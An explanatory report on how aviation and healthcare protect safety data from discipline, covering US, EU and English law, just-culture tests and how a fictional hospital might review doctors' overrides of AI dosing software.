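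The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that member states carry out through their own laws. Both ICAO's standards and the EU's rules on air operations require flight data monitoring for large airliners, with safeguards for the people whose data is collected. Monitoring remains voluntary in the United States, which gave pilots' unions there more bargaining power when programmes began.

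| Rule | Whom it restrains | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 13.401 | The FAA, in enforcement | Criminal or deliberate acts |
| Part 193 | The FAA, in disclosure | Court orders, criminal investigations and some safety needs |
| Regulation 376/2014 | Employers and public authorities | Wilful misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk |
| ICAO's Annex 19 | Member states, through their own laws | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct and crime; releases that an authority judges necessary |

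The last exception in Annex 19, ICAO's standards on safety management, is relevant to cases like Lexington. It lets an authority release protected information only if the administration of justice requires it and the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the future supply of safety information. The authority must therefore consider the effect on people who have yet to report, although secrecy isn't guaranteed. The hospital's own rules could require the same test whenever somebody wants to link an override to a name.

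### Did reports rise because of the protection?

Denmark is the best-known example of reports increasing after a change in the law. Its air traffic controllers had rarely reported their own mistakes, partly because they feared punishment and exposure in the press. In 2001 a new law made reports confidential and barred punishment of the people who filed them, except for serious misconduct. The figures usually quoted for Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, are about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it.

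Most of the increase must have come from changes in what people reported, because Danish airspace can't have become 65 times as dangerous in a year. Protection probably contributed, but the law also made reporting compulsory, and the new system attracted a lot of attention. If the system also invited reports of minor events that controllers had never had to report before, the two figures cover different kinds of events. Without a similar country that made reporting compulsory but offered no protection, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

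The hospital would have to look for a similar effect in the reason box by seeing whether more comments contained information the pharmacist could check.

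## How medicine keeps safety reporting apart from discipline

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send safety information to an outside body, much as pilots send reports to NASA. The Act protects what a hospital writes when it studies a mistake, but it doesn't protect the records of ordinary care on which the study is based, and those records make up most of an override log.

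### Patient safety organisations

A *patient safety organisation* collects information from hospitals and other providers, looks for patterns and advises the providers on how to prevent harm. Under *§ 299b–21* of the U.S. Code, it can be public or private, or part of a larger organisation, as long as the federal health department has listed it. The Act also requires that its main activity is improving safety and quality, that it has contracts with more than one provider, and that it isn't a health insurer.

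Hospitals join voluntarily. The fictional hospital might join because its pharmacist sees only a few harmful overrides a year. If 20 hospitals with the same dosing system send their analyses to one organisation, that organisation may discover that the system does not account for frailty at any of the hospitals.

The Act calls the protected material *patient safety work product*. The US health department (HHS) gave guidance on what qualifies in *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016). According to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS clarifies Patient Safety Quality Improvement Act requirements*, information can qualify if a hospital prepares it for the organisation and sends it, if the organisation produces it, or if the hospital places it in its *patient safety evaluation system* for reporting. That system is whatever the hospital uses to collect and analyse information for the organisation.

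### What the Act protects, and from whom

Protected material is *privileged*, which means a court normally can't order the hospital to hand it over or admit it as evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 299b–22*, the privilege applies in civil, criminal and administrative cases and before professional disciplinary bodies set up under state law, so a licensing board can't use the material against a doctor. The material is also confidential, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in identifiable form faces a civil penalty, which the Act set at up to $10,000 per violation.

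A separate rule protects employees who report something in good faith, either to a patient safety organisation or to their employer, intending it to reach one. The employer may not dismiss them, deny them a promotion or give them a bad credentialing evaluation for reporting. An employee who is punished this way can sue for reinstatement and back pay.

This rule protects reporting, but not the conduct described in the report. If a nurse reports that she gave the wrong drug, the Act doesn't stop the hospital from disciplining her for the mistake using the drug chart as evidence. It protects a doctor even less if software recorded her override automatically, because she didn't report anything.

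The privilege has several exceptions. Protected material can be used in a criminal case, but only after a judge has examined it in private and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. It can also be released if every provider it identifies agrees, or if an employee needs it to show that her employer punished her for reporting. Other exceptions relax confidentiality but keep the privilege, so a hospital can share material with its accrediting body or give the police evidence of a suspected crime.

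The Act's protections are weakest inside the hospital. It restricts disclosure of the hospital's own analysis and its use in official proceedings, but it does not generally ban managers from using that analysis in an appraisal. A hospital that wants such a ban has to write its own, and the Act allows contracts that require stricter confidentiality than the law does.

### One override, several copies

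The Act doesn't protect the patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, or "any other original patient or provider record". It also doesn't protect anything that the hospital collects or keeps separately from its evaluation system. Sending a copy to the patient safety organisation doesn't make the original protected.

Consider operator K417, the doctor who halved a blood thinner for a frail patient on 12 March. In the earlier example the patient did well. Suppose instead that she has a clot and sues the hospital. By then, information about the override exists in several places:

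| Material | Where it is | Could the patient's lawyer obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The order for 2.5 mg and the clinical note about falls | Medical record | Yes |
| Both doses, the times and what the screen displayed | Override log | Very probably |
| The doctor's comment that the recommended dose ignores frailty | Override log | Very probably |
| A copy of the log entry | Patient safety organisation | Normally not from the organisation, but the hospital still has the original |
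| The reviewers' verdict and the pharmacist's analysis | Evaluation system | Normally not |
| Advice to all member hospitals about frailty | Patient safety organisation | Normally not |

The lawyer can find out that the system recommended 5 mg and that the doctor rejected the recommendation 75 seconds after it appeared. The privilege normally prevents the lawyer from learning that two reviewers later judged the doctor's decision sound, or that other hospitals had found the same fault in the software. It may therefore keep out evidence that would have helped her. Her operator code does little to hide her identity, because the medical record names the person who placed the order.

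The licensing board can't use the review, but it can seek the medical record and the log under its ordinary powers. The hospital already has both, and the Act allows anyone to conduct a separate analysis of the same event for a different purpose. A manager could therefore use these original records to open a disciplinary investigation while the protected review is still under way.

Moving the whole log into the evaluation system is unlikely to solve the problem, since the hospital needs the log to run its dosing software. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (Federal Register, 2008), which contains the final rule under the Act, notes that original records usually remain available for a provider's other reporting duties. Some hospitals have tried to claim the privilege for records it doesn't cover. Fierce Healthcare reports that the health department found providers who kept patient records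 only in the evaluation system and refused to disclose them. Others destroyed an original and then claimed that the surviving copy was protected.

The comments on the software are a better candidate for protection. If the hospital collects them in a separate box, only within the evaluation system and in order to send them to the organisation, it can reasonably argue that the privilege covers them. That argument is weaker if the hospital also stores them in the log. Before she types, the doctor should know which box goes to the log and which goes to the evaluation system.

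### Courts disagree about the boundary

State reporting rules make the boundary harder to draw. After a patient died following surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, her estate asked for the incident report. Kentucky's Supreme Court held in 2014 that the federal privilege didn't cover information normally included in state-required reports. Thro, Butler and colleagues (2015), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that Congress had made such information privileged regardless of contrary state law. They represented the surgeons, so their account of the Act is an advocate's. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. Later that year, Kentucky's court softened its position, saying that judges had no reason to examine a hospital's evaluation system if the hospital had met its state reporting duties.

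The dispute extends beyond Kentucky. *How Courts And Litigants Misunderstand the Patient Safety And Quality Improvement Act* (2024), an article by lawyers, argues that Pennsylvania's courts have failed to apply the privilege properly. A hospital can explain the Act to its staff, but it should be careful about predicting how a local judge will apply it.

An employer can also use the privilege against an employee. In *Tinal v Norton Healthcare* (2015), Maria Tinal sued a hospital group for employment discrimination. She asked for records of patient harm connected with errors attributed to her, including any in which a patient got too much oxycodone, and Norton claimed the privilege. A doctor accused of careless overrides might similarly want the reviewers' verdicts on her colleagues, to show that her overrides were no worse than theirs. The Act makes an exception for employees who say they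 were punished for reporting, but not for those who allege discrimination.

Hospitals that don't use a patient safety organisation often rely on state laws that protect *peer review*, in which clinicians assess each other's work. Those laws may not help in a federal lawsuit. The Federal Bar Association (2013) points out that federal law doesn't widely recognise a peer review privilege, and that hospitals may have to disclose peer review material in cases about employment discrimination or competition.

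### England's protected investigations

Staff in English hospitals usually report incidents through their employer's own system, which passes the reports to a national database called Learn from Patient Safety Events. The national database exists for learning, but the employer keeps a copy of each report and investigates most incidents itself. English law gives these local reports no general privilege like the one in the American Act.

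Much stronger protection covers a small number of national investigations. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which took its present form in October 2023, investigates risks to patients across the health service. The *Health and Care Act 2022* bars HSSIB's investigations from assessing blame or liability, or deciding whether a regulator should act against somebody. The reports can't name the staff involved without their consent.

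HSSIB's investigators can require people to answer questions, unless the answers might incriminate them, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. In exchange, HSSIB may not disclose the evidence it holds, and its staff commit an offence if they knowingly or recklessly break this rule. Its reports aren't admissible in court, in an employment tribunal or before a professional regulator unless the High Court allows it after deciding that the interests of justice outweigh any harm to future investigations and to the safety of care. ICAO's Annex 19 contains a similar test. HSSIB may disclose material without a court order if that is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients.

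If HSSIB investigated dosing software and interviewed doctor K417, she could explain that her ward had complained about the system for a year and nobody had listened. Her statement would be protected, but other bodies could still get the log from the hospital. HSSIB's *Sharing information* explains that they can interview the same people and use their own powers to obtain the same patient notes and administrative records.

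People have disputed how far the protection should go. The government at first planned to let coroners see the evidence, according to *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body* in MDU Journal, whose publisher defends doctors in legal disputes and campaigned for stronger protection. The final Act doesn't give coroners that exemption. Hodge Jones & Allen, a law firm that represents patients, objects that the protection goes too far. Its article *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, named after HSSIB's predecessor, says the Act ended a client's arguable claim to see documents from an investigation. Patients can still ask the hospital for their records, but they may never see the most candid account of what went wrong.

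The government nearly changed who runs these investigations. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet published in May, set out a plan to abolish HSSIB and move its work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects care providers and can prosecute them. The department promised to keep the evidence from CQC's other staff. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) describes objections from patient safety managers, who doubted that staff would keep trusting this protection. Patient Safety Learning also reported CQC's own warning that one part of CQC might ask the High Court for evidence while another part argued against disclosure.

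In October 2026 the government dropped the plan, and the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet to say that the latest proposals preserve HSSIB's current status. The objections to the plan apply equally to an override log. Even with excellent rules for its reviewers, a hospital could lose doctors' trust by placing the reviewers in the department that handles discipline.

### Radiology stops keeping score

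Radiology offers a closer parallel to override review, because it has changed how colleagues examine each other's disagreements. Under *scored peer review*, a radiologist reading a new scan also checks and scores a colleague's report on an earlier one. In RADPEER, a programme the American College of Radiology launched in 2002, a score of 1 means agreement and higher scores mean more serious discrepancies. Hospitals could use these scores in the regular evaluations that doctors must pass to keep working there.

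Radiologists who score a colleague's work have reason to be lenient, because a bad score may damage the colleague's career and the same colleague may score them next month. *Peer Feedback, Learning, and Improvement* (Larson, Donnelly and colleagues, 2017) therefore argued for *peer learning*, which has no scores. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including their own mistakes and difficult findings that somebody caught. The radiologist who read the scan receives private feedback, and the department discusses selected cases without names.

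The College accepts peer learning as an alternative to scored review for accreditation if the department keeps peer learning content out of individual performance evaluations. The department can still check that everyone takes part, but it has to judge competence from other evidence.

*Transition From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Donnelly, Dorfman and colleagues, 2018) covers the first 16 months after one American department made such a change. Radiologists reviewed about 12,000 cases and found something to learn in about 1,140. They found lessons in about 4% of the randomly selected cases and 96% of the cases that radiologists chose to submit. Those percentages imply that roughly 720 submitted cases, 6% of the total, produced about three-fifths of the lessons. Most lessons concerned findings that the radiologist had missed, and the next most common concerned problems with the written report.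 Submissions increased during the study, and radiologists described the new process as non-punitive.

The 96% is less impressive than it looks, since people submit a case because they have found something in it. The study also didn't establish whether patients received better diagnoses. Still, it suggests that the fictional hospital should use both random samples and volunteered cases. The hospital can estimate an error rate from its random samples of 150 overrides and 150 acceptances, but not from volunteered cases. Inviting staff to submit puzzling cases would probably produce more lessons per hour of review.

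Some departments have also begun to examine disagreements between radiologists and AI. Cavallo, de Oliveira Santo and colleagues (2023) describe a programme in which AI searched emergency patients' CT scans for lung nodules while other software read the radiologists' reports. If the AI found a nodule that the report didn't mention, somebody checked the scan. A department could send confirmed misses to peer learning and false alarms to the supplier. The programme shows that this kind of review is feasible, but not how common it is or whether departments keep the results out of appraisals. It would also miss nodules that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked.

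### What hospital staff believe

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has published survey results from hospitals for almost two decades. One of its original measures combined three questions: whether staff feel their mistakes are held against them, whether a report seems to target the person instead of the problem, and whether staff worry that mistakes go into their personnel files. The average share of answers indicating no blame was 43% in 2007, 45% in 2016 and 47% in 2018. This measure usually scored lowest of the survey's 12. In 2018, more than half of respondents said they had reported no events in the previous year.

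AHRQ has since introduced a new questionnaire, in which roughly six in ten answers about the response to errors have been positive. This doesn't necessarily mean hospitals have become less punitive, because the questions are different and include one about whether the unit learns from errors. Hospitals also volunteer to take part, so those with the worst cultures may be missing.

Nearly two-fifths of health service staff in England don't feel safe to speak up about concerns, according to Patient Safety Learning's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), which cites the NHS Staff Survey. That figure includes people who answered "neither agree nor disagree", and the question covers much more than errors. Another question in the survey is whether the employer treats staff involved in an error fairly, and in recent years about six in ten of those who gave an opinion have agreed.

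A large minority of staff in these surveys expect blame, and that expectation alone can make a doctor less candid when recording the reason for an override. The surveys don't measure how often hospitals punish people.

### Evidence on just-culture programmes

Many hospitals have responded by adopting a just-culture policy and training managers to use it. *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (Edwards, 2018) found that most of the hospitals surveyed had done so, yet AHRQ's national scores for blame had barely improved. This suggests that announcing a policy isn't enough. It is weak evidence against just culture itself, because a hospital can announce a policy and go on disciplining people as before.

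A more thorough programme at Mersey Care, a mental health and community care provider in north-west England, had more encouraging results. From 2016, managers there responded to incidents by first asking who had been hurt and what they needed, instead of who had broken a rule. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, report fewer suspensions and dismissals and more reports of adverse events. They attribute savings of about £2.5 million to the programme.

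However, that study compared one organisation before and after the change, without a similar organisation that had not made the change. The estimate of savings depends on how much of the improvement the researchers credited to the programme. Neither study shows that fewer patients came to harm.

As with the Danish figures, a rise in reports may have other causes, including a rise in errors. Reviewers could check whether errors rose by looking for them in random samples of patient records from before and after a programme. If they find 50 errors in each sample, and staff had reported 5 of the first 50 and 15 of the second, staff have become more willing to report.

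### Why medicine's separation is weaker than aviation's

The main American rule on flight data generally stops the FAA from using even the original recordings in enforcement, whereas the 2005 Act protects the later analysis and leaves the original record available. State licensing boards, including the one that revoked RaDonda Vaught's licence, have made no promise like the FAA's. Each state runs its own, so no single board could make that promise for the whole country.

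Malpractice suits make the original records hard to protect. A suit often concerns one patient and a few named clinicians, and the patient may have no other way to find out what happened. Hiding the medical record would protect staff but disadvantage people they may have injured. The threat of a suit also affects how doctors use the software, and experiments with mock jurors have tested whether rejecting an AI's advice makes a doctor look more at fault. A settlement can also affect a doctor's future employment, because insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals must consult when they appoint doctors and every two years afterwards.

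Employers are even harder to keep away from the data. A gatekeeper can keep pilots' names from an airline's analysts, but a hospital can't hide who prescribed a drug, because the nurse about to give it may need to ask the prescriber a question. Anyone with access to both the log and the patient's record can match K417 to a name by looking up a single order. The hospital can restrict who may make that match and what they may do with it, but the restriction works only if managers obey it, and they could find the name in a minute.

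## Deciding when an override may lead to discipline

Once a manager has matched K417 to a name, the hospital needs a way to decide whether her override could justify disciplining her. The psychologist James Reason and the engineer and lawyer David Marx each devised an influential test. Under both tests, the answer should depend on what she intended and knew, not on how badly the patient fared.

### Reason's sequence of questions

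Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, proposes a decision tree for actions that contributed to an accident or nearly caused one. One event may involve several such actions, and the assessor goes through the questions separately for each:

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, the matter probably belongs with the police.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorised drug? If so, they are highly culpable, though less so if they took it to treat an illness.
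3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, this may be recklessness. If it wasn't, the system induced the violation.
4. Could a well-motivated colleague with similar skills and qualifications have made the same error in similar circumstances? If so, the error is probably blameless, though someone with a history of such errors may need training or counselling.
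5. If a colleague would not have made the error, did the person lack training or experience, or did the employer select the wrong person for the job? If so, the system induced the error. If not, the person may have been negligent.

The fourth question is the *substitution test*, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston and would put to a "jury" of the person's peers. A person who fails it isn't necessarily culpable. A technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster would have failed, because he had largely taught himself and picked up bad habits. But the inquiry found he had never had adequate training or supervision, so Reason attributes the error mainly to the system.

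James Reason favours severe sanctions for sabotage and for dangerous use of alcohol or drugs. He wants careful judgement in cases of possible recklessness or negligence, and would normally treat the rest as blameless. He estimates, from experience rather than data, that perhaps 90% or more of cases are blameless.

### Marx's three kinds of behaviour

In *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, Marx (2001) explains why breaking a rule isn't enough to justify punishment. In one of his scenarios, a hospital worker draws blood from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. To turn them off sooner, she labels the tubes at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside, where the rules require it. She then labels somebody else's tube by mistake, and the patient has a reaction to the wrong blood. She knowingly broke the rule but didn't see that she was taking a serious risk.

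In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he sorts conduct into three kinds:

| Behaviour | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | The person inadvertently does the wrong thing | Support the person and improve the system |
| At-risk behaviour | The person takes a shortcut without recognising the risk, or believing it justified | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
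| Reckless behaviour | The person consciously disregards a serious and unjustifiable risk | Discipline |

Negligence is harder to classify. A doctor who writes 100 mg instead of 10 mg should have noticed the mistake but didn't. In 2001, Marx wrote that most employers allowed discipline for such a mistake, while many of those trying to learn from mistakes had raised the threshold for discipline to recklessness. Under the three-part scheme, such a mistake is a human error.

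### The current NHS tool

NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) is England's official version of these questions. It replaced the 2018 just culture guide, according to AHCS's *NHS England launch “Being Fair” tool for fair responses to safety incidents*, so a hospital policy that still relies on the guide is out of date. The guide had replaced a decision tree developed from Reason's work, according to NHS England's *A just culture guide*.

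A hospital may use the tool only if an inquiry into how the system contributed to an incident has raised concerns about somebody's conduct or fitness to practise. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team must use it together.

The assessors begin with the substitution test, which asks whether comparable colleagues would have done the same. If so, they continue the inquiry into the system but stop asking about the individual, unless they are still concerned about recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. Otherwise, they check whether the person had proper supervision and the same training as their colleagues, and allow for differences in background, such as training in another country. They then ask whether an agreed protocol applied and whether staff could realistically follow it.

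The assessors wait until after this to consider whether the person was reckless, neglectful or malicious. They then ask about drugs, alcohol and illness, and after that about any mitigating circumstances. Discipline is one possible outcome, along with remediation, supervision and more training.

The order of the questions affects people who share a bad habit with their whole ward. In Reason's tree, the assessor asks about broken rules before applying the substitution test, which asks whether colleagues would have done the same, although Reason adds that the test is somewhat relevant to rule-breaking too. In the NHS tool, the assessors learn at the start that the whole ward shares the habit.

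### One dismissed warning in three versions

Suppose a patient at the fictional hospital weighs 48 kg. The daily maximum for a drug is 5 mg per kilogram, or 240 mg for this patient, and the hospital prohibits higher doses unless a consultant approves them. A doctor orders 400 mg. A maximum-dose warning appears, and four seconds later she dismisses it with the comment "weight wrong". The patient spends two days in intensive care and recovers.

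The log entry is the same in each of these versions:

- The doctor misread the patient's weight as 84 kg, for which the maximum would be 420 mg, and thought the software had made the mistake.
- The software often uses weights from old admissions. The doctor dismisses most maximum-dose warnings because most are false, and assumed that this one was too.
- The doctor knew that the weight was correct and that the hospital prohibited the dose. She invented the reason to avoid telephoning a consultant.

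| Question | What the log can contribute | What the log can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Did she misread the weight? | The weight on the screen | What she believed the weight to be |
| Was she following a common habit? | How often she and her colleagues dismiss this warning | Whether her colleagues would have checked this patient |
| Did she knowingly order a prohibited dose? | Whether the screen displayed the maximum | Whether she read it, and why she gave a false reason |

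*The misread weight* is a human error under Marx's scheme, and it is blameless under Reason's if colleagues could easily have made the same mistake. The best evidence that the doctor misread the weight would be something she wrote before the warning appeared, such as a note giving it as 84 kg or another order calculated from it. Her own account after the patient collapsed is weaker evidence, since the doctor who invented her reason might say the same thing. The hospital should also find out whether the warning displayed the weight it used. If it displayed only "above maximum dose", the doctor had little chance of discovering her mistake.

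*The habitual dismissal* is at-risk behaviour if the doctor didn't recognise the danger. The log is more useful here. Suppose the warning appeared 300 times in three months, doctors dismissed it 276 times (92%), and reviewers found that nearly all the dismissals they sampled were justified. A comparable colleague would then almost certainly have dismissed the warning too.

But this dose was 67% above the maximum. Suppose that only 20 of the 300 warnings concerned doses more than 50% above the maximum, and doctors dismissed 8 of those. On those figures, a comparable colleague would probably not have dismissed the warning. This comparison is closer to the doctor's case than one using all 300 warnings, but 20 is a small sample, and the assessors could reach either answer depending on which figures they choose.

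The likely response is to coach the doctor about large excesses, correct the old weights and make the warning show how large the excess is. Punishing her would also make it harder to learn about the habit. Marx reports that over half of the maintenance mishaps at one American airline involved knowing violations. Most of these violations were customs whose dangers the workforce hadn't recognised. He argues that if employers punish every such violation, staff will claim they followed the procedure.

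*The invented reason* points to recklessness, but the hospital would have to show that the doctor knew the weight, the rule and the danger. A record that she weighed the patient herself that morning at 48 kg would help show that she knew the weight. The assessors also need to know whether she could have reached a consultant. If consultants take an hour to answer at night and the patient urgently needed the drug, the rule may have been unworkable. Marx accepts that breaking a rule is sometimes right for the patient.

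A false reason doesn't prove recklessness by itself, since doctors enter many inaccurate reasons just to get past a required field. A false reason is much more serious when it hides a danger from someone who would otherwise have stopped the order. In another of Marx's scenarios, a laboratory worker forges a colleague's initials to avoid asking a supervisor she dislikes for a second check. She issues the correct blood and nobody is harmed, but Marx still calls her conduct reckless.

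### The same questions after a harmful acceptance

Now suppose the software itself recommends 400 mg because it has an old weight of 84 kg on file. The doctor accepts, and the patient again ends up in intensive care. If the hospital investigates only doctors who override, it won't investigate this one.

The same three explanations could apply here. The doctor may have misread 48 kg as 84 kg, so that the recommendation looked right. She may accept nearly every recommendation because the software is usually right. Or she may have known that the dose was dangerous and accepted it because she expected the software to be blamed. That would be reckless, even though she followed the recommendation. Marx mentions an extreme form, *malicious compliance*, in which a disgruntled employee follows a flawed procedure to cause damage.

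The assessors have to apply the tests carefully to avoid favouring acceptance. The hospital's clinicians accept 88% of all recommendations, so if the assessors ask whether a colleague would have accepted, the answer will nearly always be yes. They should ask instead whether a colleague who could see this patient and this screen would have accepted this dose. The hospital's rules can also favour acceptance. Only people who override can break a policy to "follow the recommendation unless there is good reason not to". A rule that doctors must check the patient's weight before ordering certain drugs would apply whether they accept or override.

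Pressure from managers should count as a mitigating circumstance. If a doctor accepted a doubtful dose because her department had a target for agreement with the software, she was responding to the hospital's own instructions.

### Whether assessors reach the same verdict

Research on Marx's categories suggests that people often disagree about how to classify conduct. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short videos of unsafe care to 449 people in Spain, including health professionals, managers, journalists and patients' representatives. Each person watched two of seven videos and classified the behaviour as honest error, at-risk or reckless. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from random choice.

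Participants' answers matched the researchers' most often for behaviour the researchers considered reckless, at 67.4%. About a third of answers put this behaviour in a milder category, and in a real case that difference could decide whether somebody is disciplined or coached.

The researchers settled the reference answers themselves after testing the videos on 60 health professionals, and don't claim the answers are objectively correct. They also excluded people who had served on patient safety or just culture committees. Trained assessors with a full case file might agree more often. The overall figure doesn't show how closely two managers would agree with each other.

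*Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, by Cromie, reports a study of staff at an aviation maintenance company. In one scenario, a junior technician uses an unapproved tool and damages a part, at a cost of $200,000. The possible penalties range from nothing to dismissal. Further facts make him look less culpable: he would have had to wait an hour for the right tool, he had often seen senior colleagues use the wrong one, and his manager had told him to finish before the manager got back.

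Cromie concludes that staff reasoned in line with just culture, but the level of discipline they started from varied with their site, region, role and experience. Managers were less punitive than operational staff, so a jury of peers may not be more lenient than a manager. The presentation gives no figures for the size of these differences.

The hospital could measure how consistent its managers are by giving 20 of them the three versions of the dismissed warning and having them answer separately. If they can't agree on a written case with all the facts supplied, they are unlikely to agree on a real one.

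### How the outcome affects blame

The outcome bias that the Dutch supervisors showed can affect decisions about discipline too. Marx calls it *severity bias*. Lorenzo and colleagues left deaths out of their videos to limit this effect, so their results don't show how much a death would change the verdict.

According to Marx, a Texas hospital once built severity bias into its rules. It gave nurses points for medication errors based on the type of error, the class of drug, how the nurse gave it and what happened to the patient. A harmless result added 5 points and a death added 70. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose their job.

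Under those rules, an error rated most serious on every measure except patient harm would score 22 points if the patient was unharmed, enough for a written warning. An error rated least serious on those same measures would score 74 if the patient died. The three versions of the dismissed warning would all score the same, because the rules assigned no points for the doctor's knowledge or intentions.

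Marx recommends treating reckless conduct the same way whether or not anybody was hurt. A hospital will struggle to do this if it investigates only when somebody was hurt. Assessors may never hear of a doctor who invents reasons for overrides every week, while a doctor who harms a patient by misreading a single weight faces an inquiry. Assessors can at least write down what they would have recommended had the patient been unharmed, and explain any difference from their actual recommendation.

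### The dispute over who draws the line

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008), in *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?*, argues that an act is culpable only because of how people choose to describe it. His example is a British surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. One could also describe the deaths in ways that suggest different remedies, either as a failure to help foreign doctors adapt or as a failure of the hospital, which gave him medical students as assistants instead of regular junior doctors.

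Dekker finds the same problem in Reason's questions, because somebody has to decide what counts as intent, a workable procedure or a deficiency in training. The two sets of figures for the maximum-dose warning support his point, since whoever chooses the comparison can largely determine the verdict. Legal protections have this weakness too. Dekker notes that a European directive barred states from prosecuting people who reported incidents, except for gross negligence, but left each state's courts to define it.

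However, some differences between the three versions don't depend on who judges them. Whether the doctor knew that the patient weighed 48 kg is a matter of fact, even if nobody can prove it. Dekker accepts that people can judge culpability, but objects to guidance that presents the line as fixed. The hospital can respond by naming the assessors in advance, including clinicians who do the same work, and requiring written reasons that the doctor can challenge.

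A related complaint is that these categories still direct attention towards a culprit. *Reflections on Just Culture* (2023), an article in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight*, observes that many people use the term "human error" to infer cause and culpability. Even when a hospital calls a doctor's mistake blameless, its inquiry may end with her, without anyone asking why two patients' weights appeared side by side on the screen.

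The NHS tool partly meets this complaint, because nobody may use it until an inquiry into the system has started. But that inquiry can still lose momentum once the assessors have identified a person. The hospital should keep the verdict on the doctor out of the safety report, and fix the screen whatever the verdict is. Most overrides, including most mistaken ones, need no verdict on the person who made them.

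### Whether leniency protects careless staff

Others think just culture is too soft. Reason quotes Lord Denning, a British judge, who ruled in 1978 that in some highly skilled jobs a single failure could justify dismissal. Reason replies that everyone in such jobs will eventually make a mistake, so employers would have to dismiss them all.

A better argument for punishing negligence, which Marx cites from a commentary on American criminal law, is that the threat of punishment gives people an extra motive to take care before they act. A doctor who might lose her job over a misread weight may look twice, but she also has a reason to hide the mistake if she makes it anyway. Dekker cites a report that the number of incident reports fell by half after air traffic controllers involved in a near miss were prosecuted.

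Punishing more people would also mean punishing more innocent people. Suppose Reason is right that 90 of every 100 unsafe acts are blameless, and that assessors reach the correct verdict 90% of the time. They will correctly assign blame for 9 of the 10 culpable acts and wrongly assign it for 9 of the 90 blameless ones, so half of their findings of blame will be wrong. Better evidence would reduce that share, which is a reason to reserve discipline for cases with clear proof.

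The hospital still doesn't have to tolerate a doctor who keeps inventing justifications. According to Reason, front-line staff usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are, and letting them carry on damages morale and endangers colleagues. If the doctor who dismissed warnings out of habit does so again after being coached on the danger of large excesses, the hospital can prove that she knew about it.

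The hospital may also need to restrict a doctor who isn't to blame. Someone who repeatedly misreads weights might need an eye test or a second check on her orders. The hospital should base such a decision on reviewed cases, not on her override rate.

### Restorative practice

The start of the NHS tool also draws on *restorative practice*, the approach Mersey Care adopted. NHS England tells assessors to consider three questions from Dekker before any question about conduct: who is hurt, what do they need, and whose responsibility is it to meet that need?

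After the overdose, the aim is to repair the damage, though the doctor still has to account for her conduct. The patient needs treatment, an honest explanation and probably an apology. The nurse who gave the drug trusted the order and may be badly shaken. The doctor may need support before she prescribes again, and the pharmacist has to get the old weights corrected. If the patient wants a meeting, the doctor can explain what she did and hear how it affected the patient.

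NHS Resolution's *Being Fair* calls for a culture that is "restorative for all and not retributive or adversarial", but a restorative approach can't replace discipline in every case. If the doctor invented her reason for the override, an apology to the patient does little to protect future patients. The hospital could support everyone affected and still restrict her practice or dismiss her.

The fall in suspensions at Mersey Care is hard to interpret because managers decide whom to suspend and may just have been following the new policy. The fall also doesn't show whether they were lenient with the right people. A stronger study would introduce the approach in some hospitals before others, and ask injured patients as well as staff whether they thought the response was fair.

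## What the law says about using override records against staff

The hospital must obey laws on record-keeping, data protection, employment and evidence, even if its own rules on discipline are fair. Some of these laws require an organisation to keep a log, but far fewer stop a manager from using it against the people whose actions it records.

### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article doesn't expressly require a record of each override. But overseers must be able to override the system, and without such records an organisation would struggle to show an inspector that overseers ever use this power.

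The Act doesn't generally require the log to name the operator either. Article 12 requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the log must identify the people who checked the match. Compliance specialists may still ask for an operator ID. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for gaps in an organisation's compliance with the Act, and includes an operator ID among the mandatory log fields. A code such as K417 could meet that requirement without putting a name in the log.

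The supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A hospital that expects lawsuits may want to keep its logs for years, but data protection law doesn't let it keep personal data for longer than it needs to.

Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. This duty applies more clearly to software that assesses staff than to software that recommends doses for patients. The people who oversee a system must have the competence, training and authority to do so, but the Act doesn't forbid employers from disciplining them for an override. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but rejecting a recommended dose doesn't count as reporting a breach.

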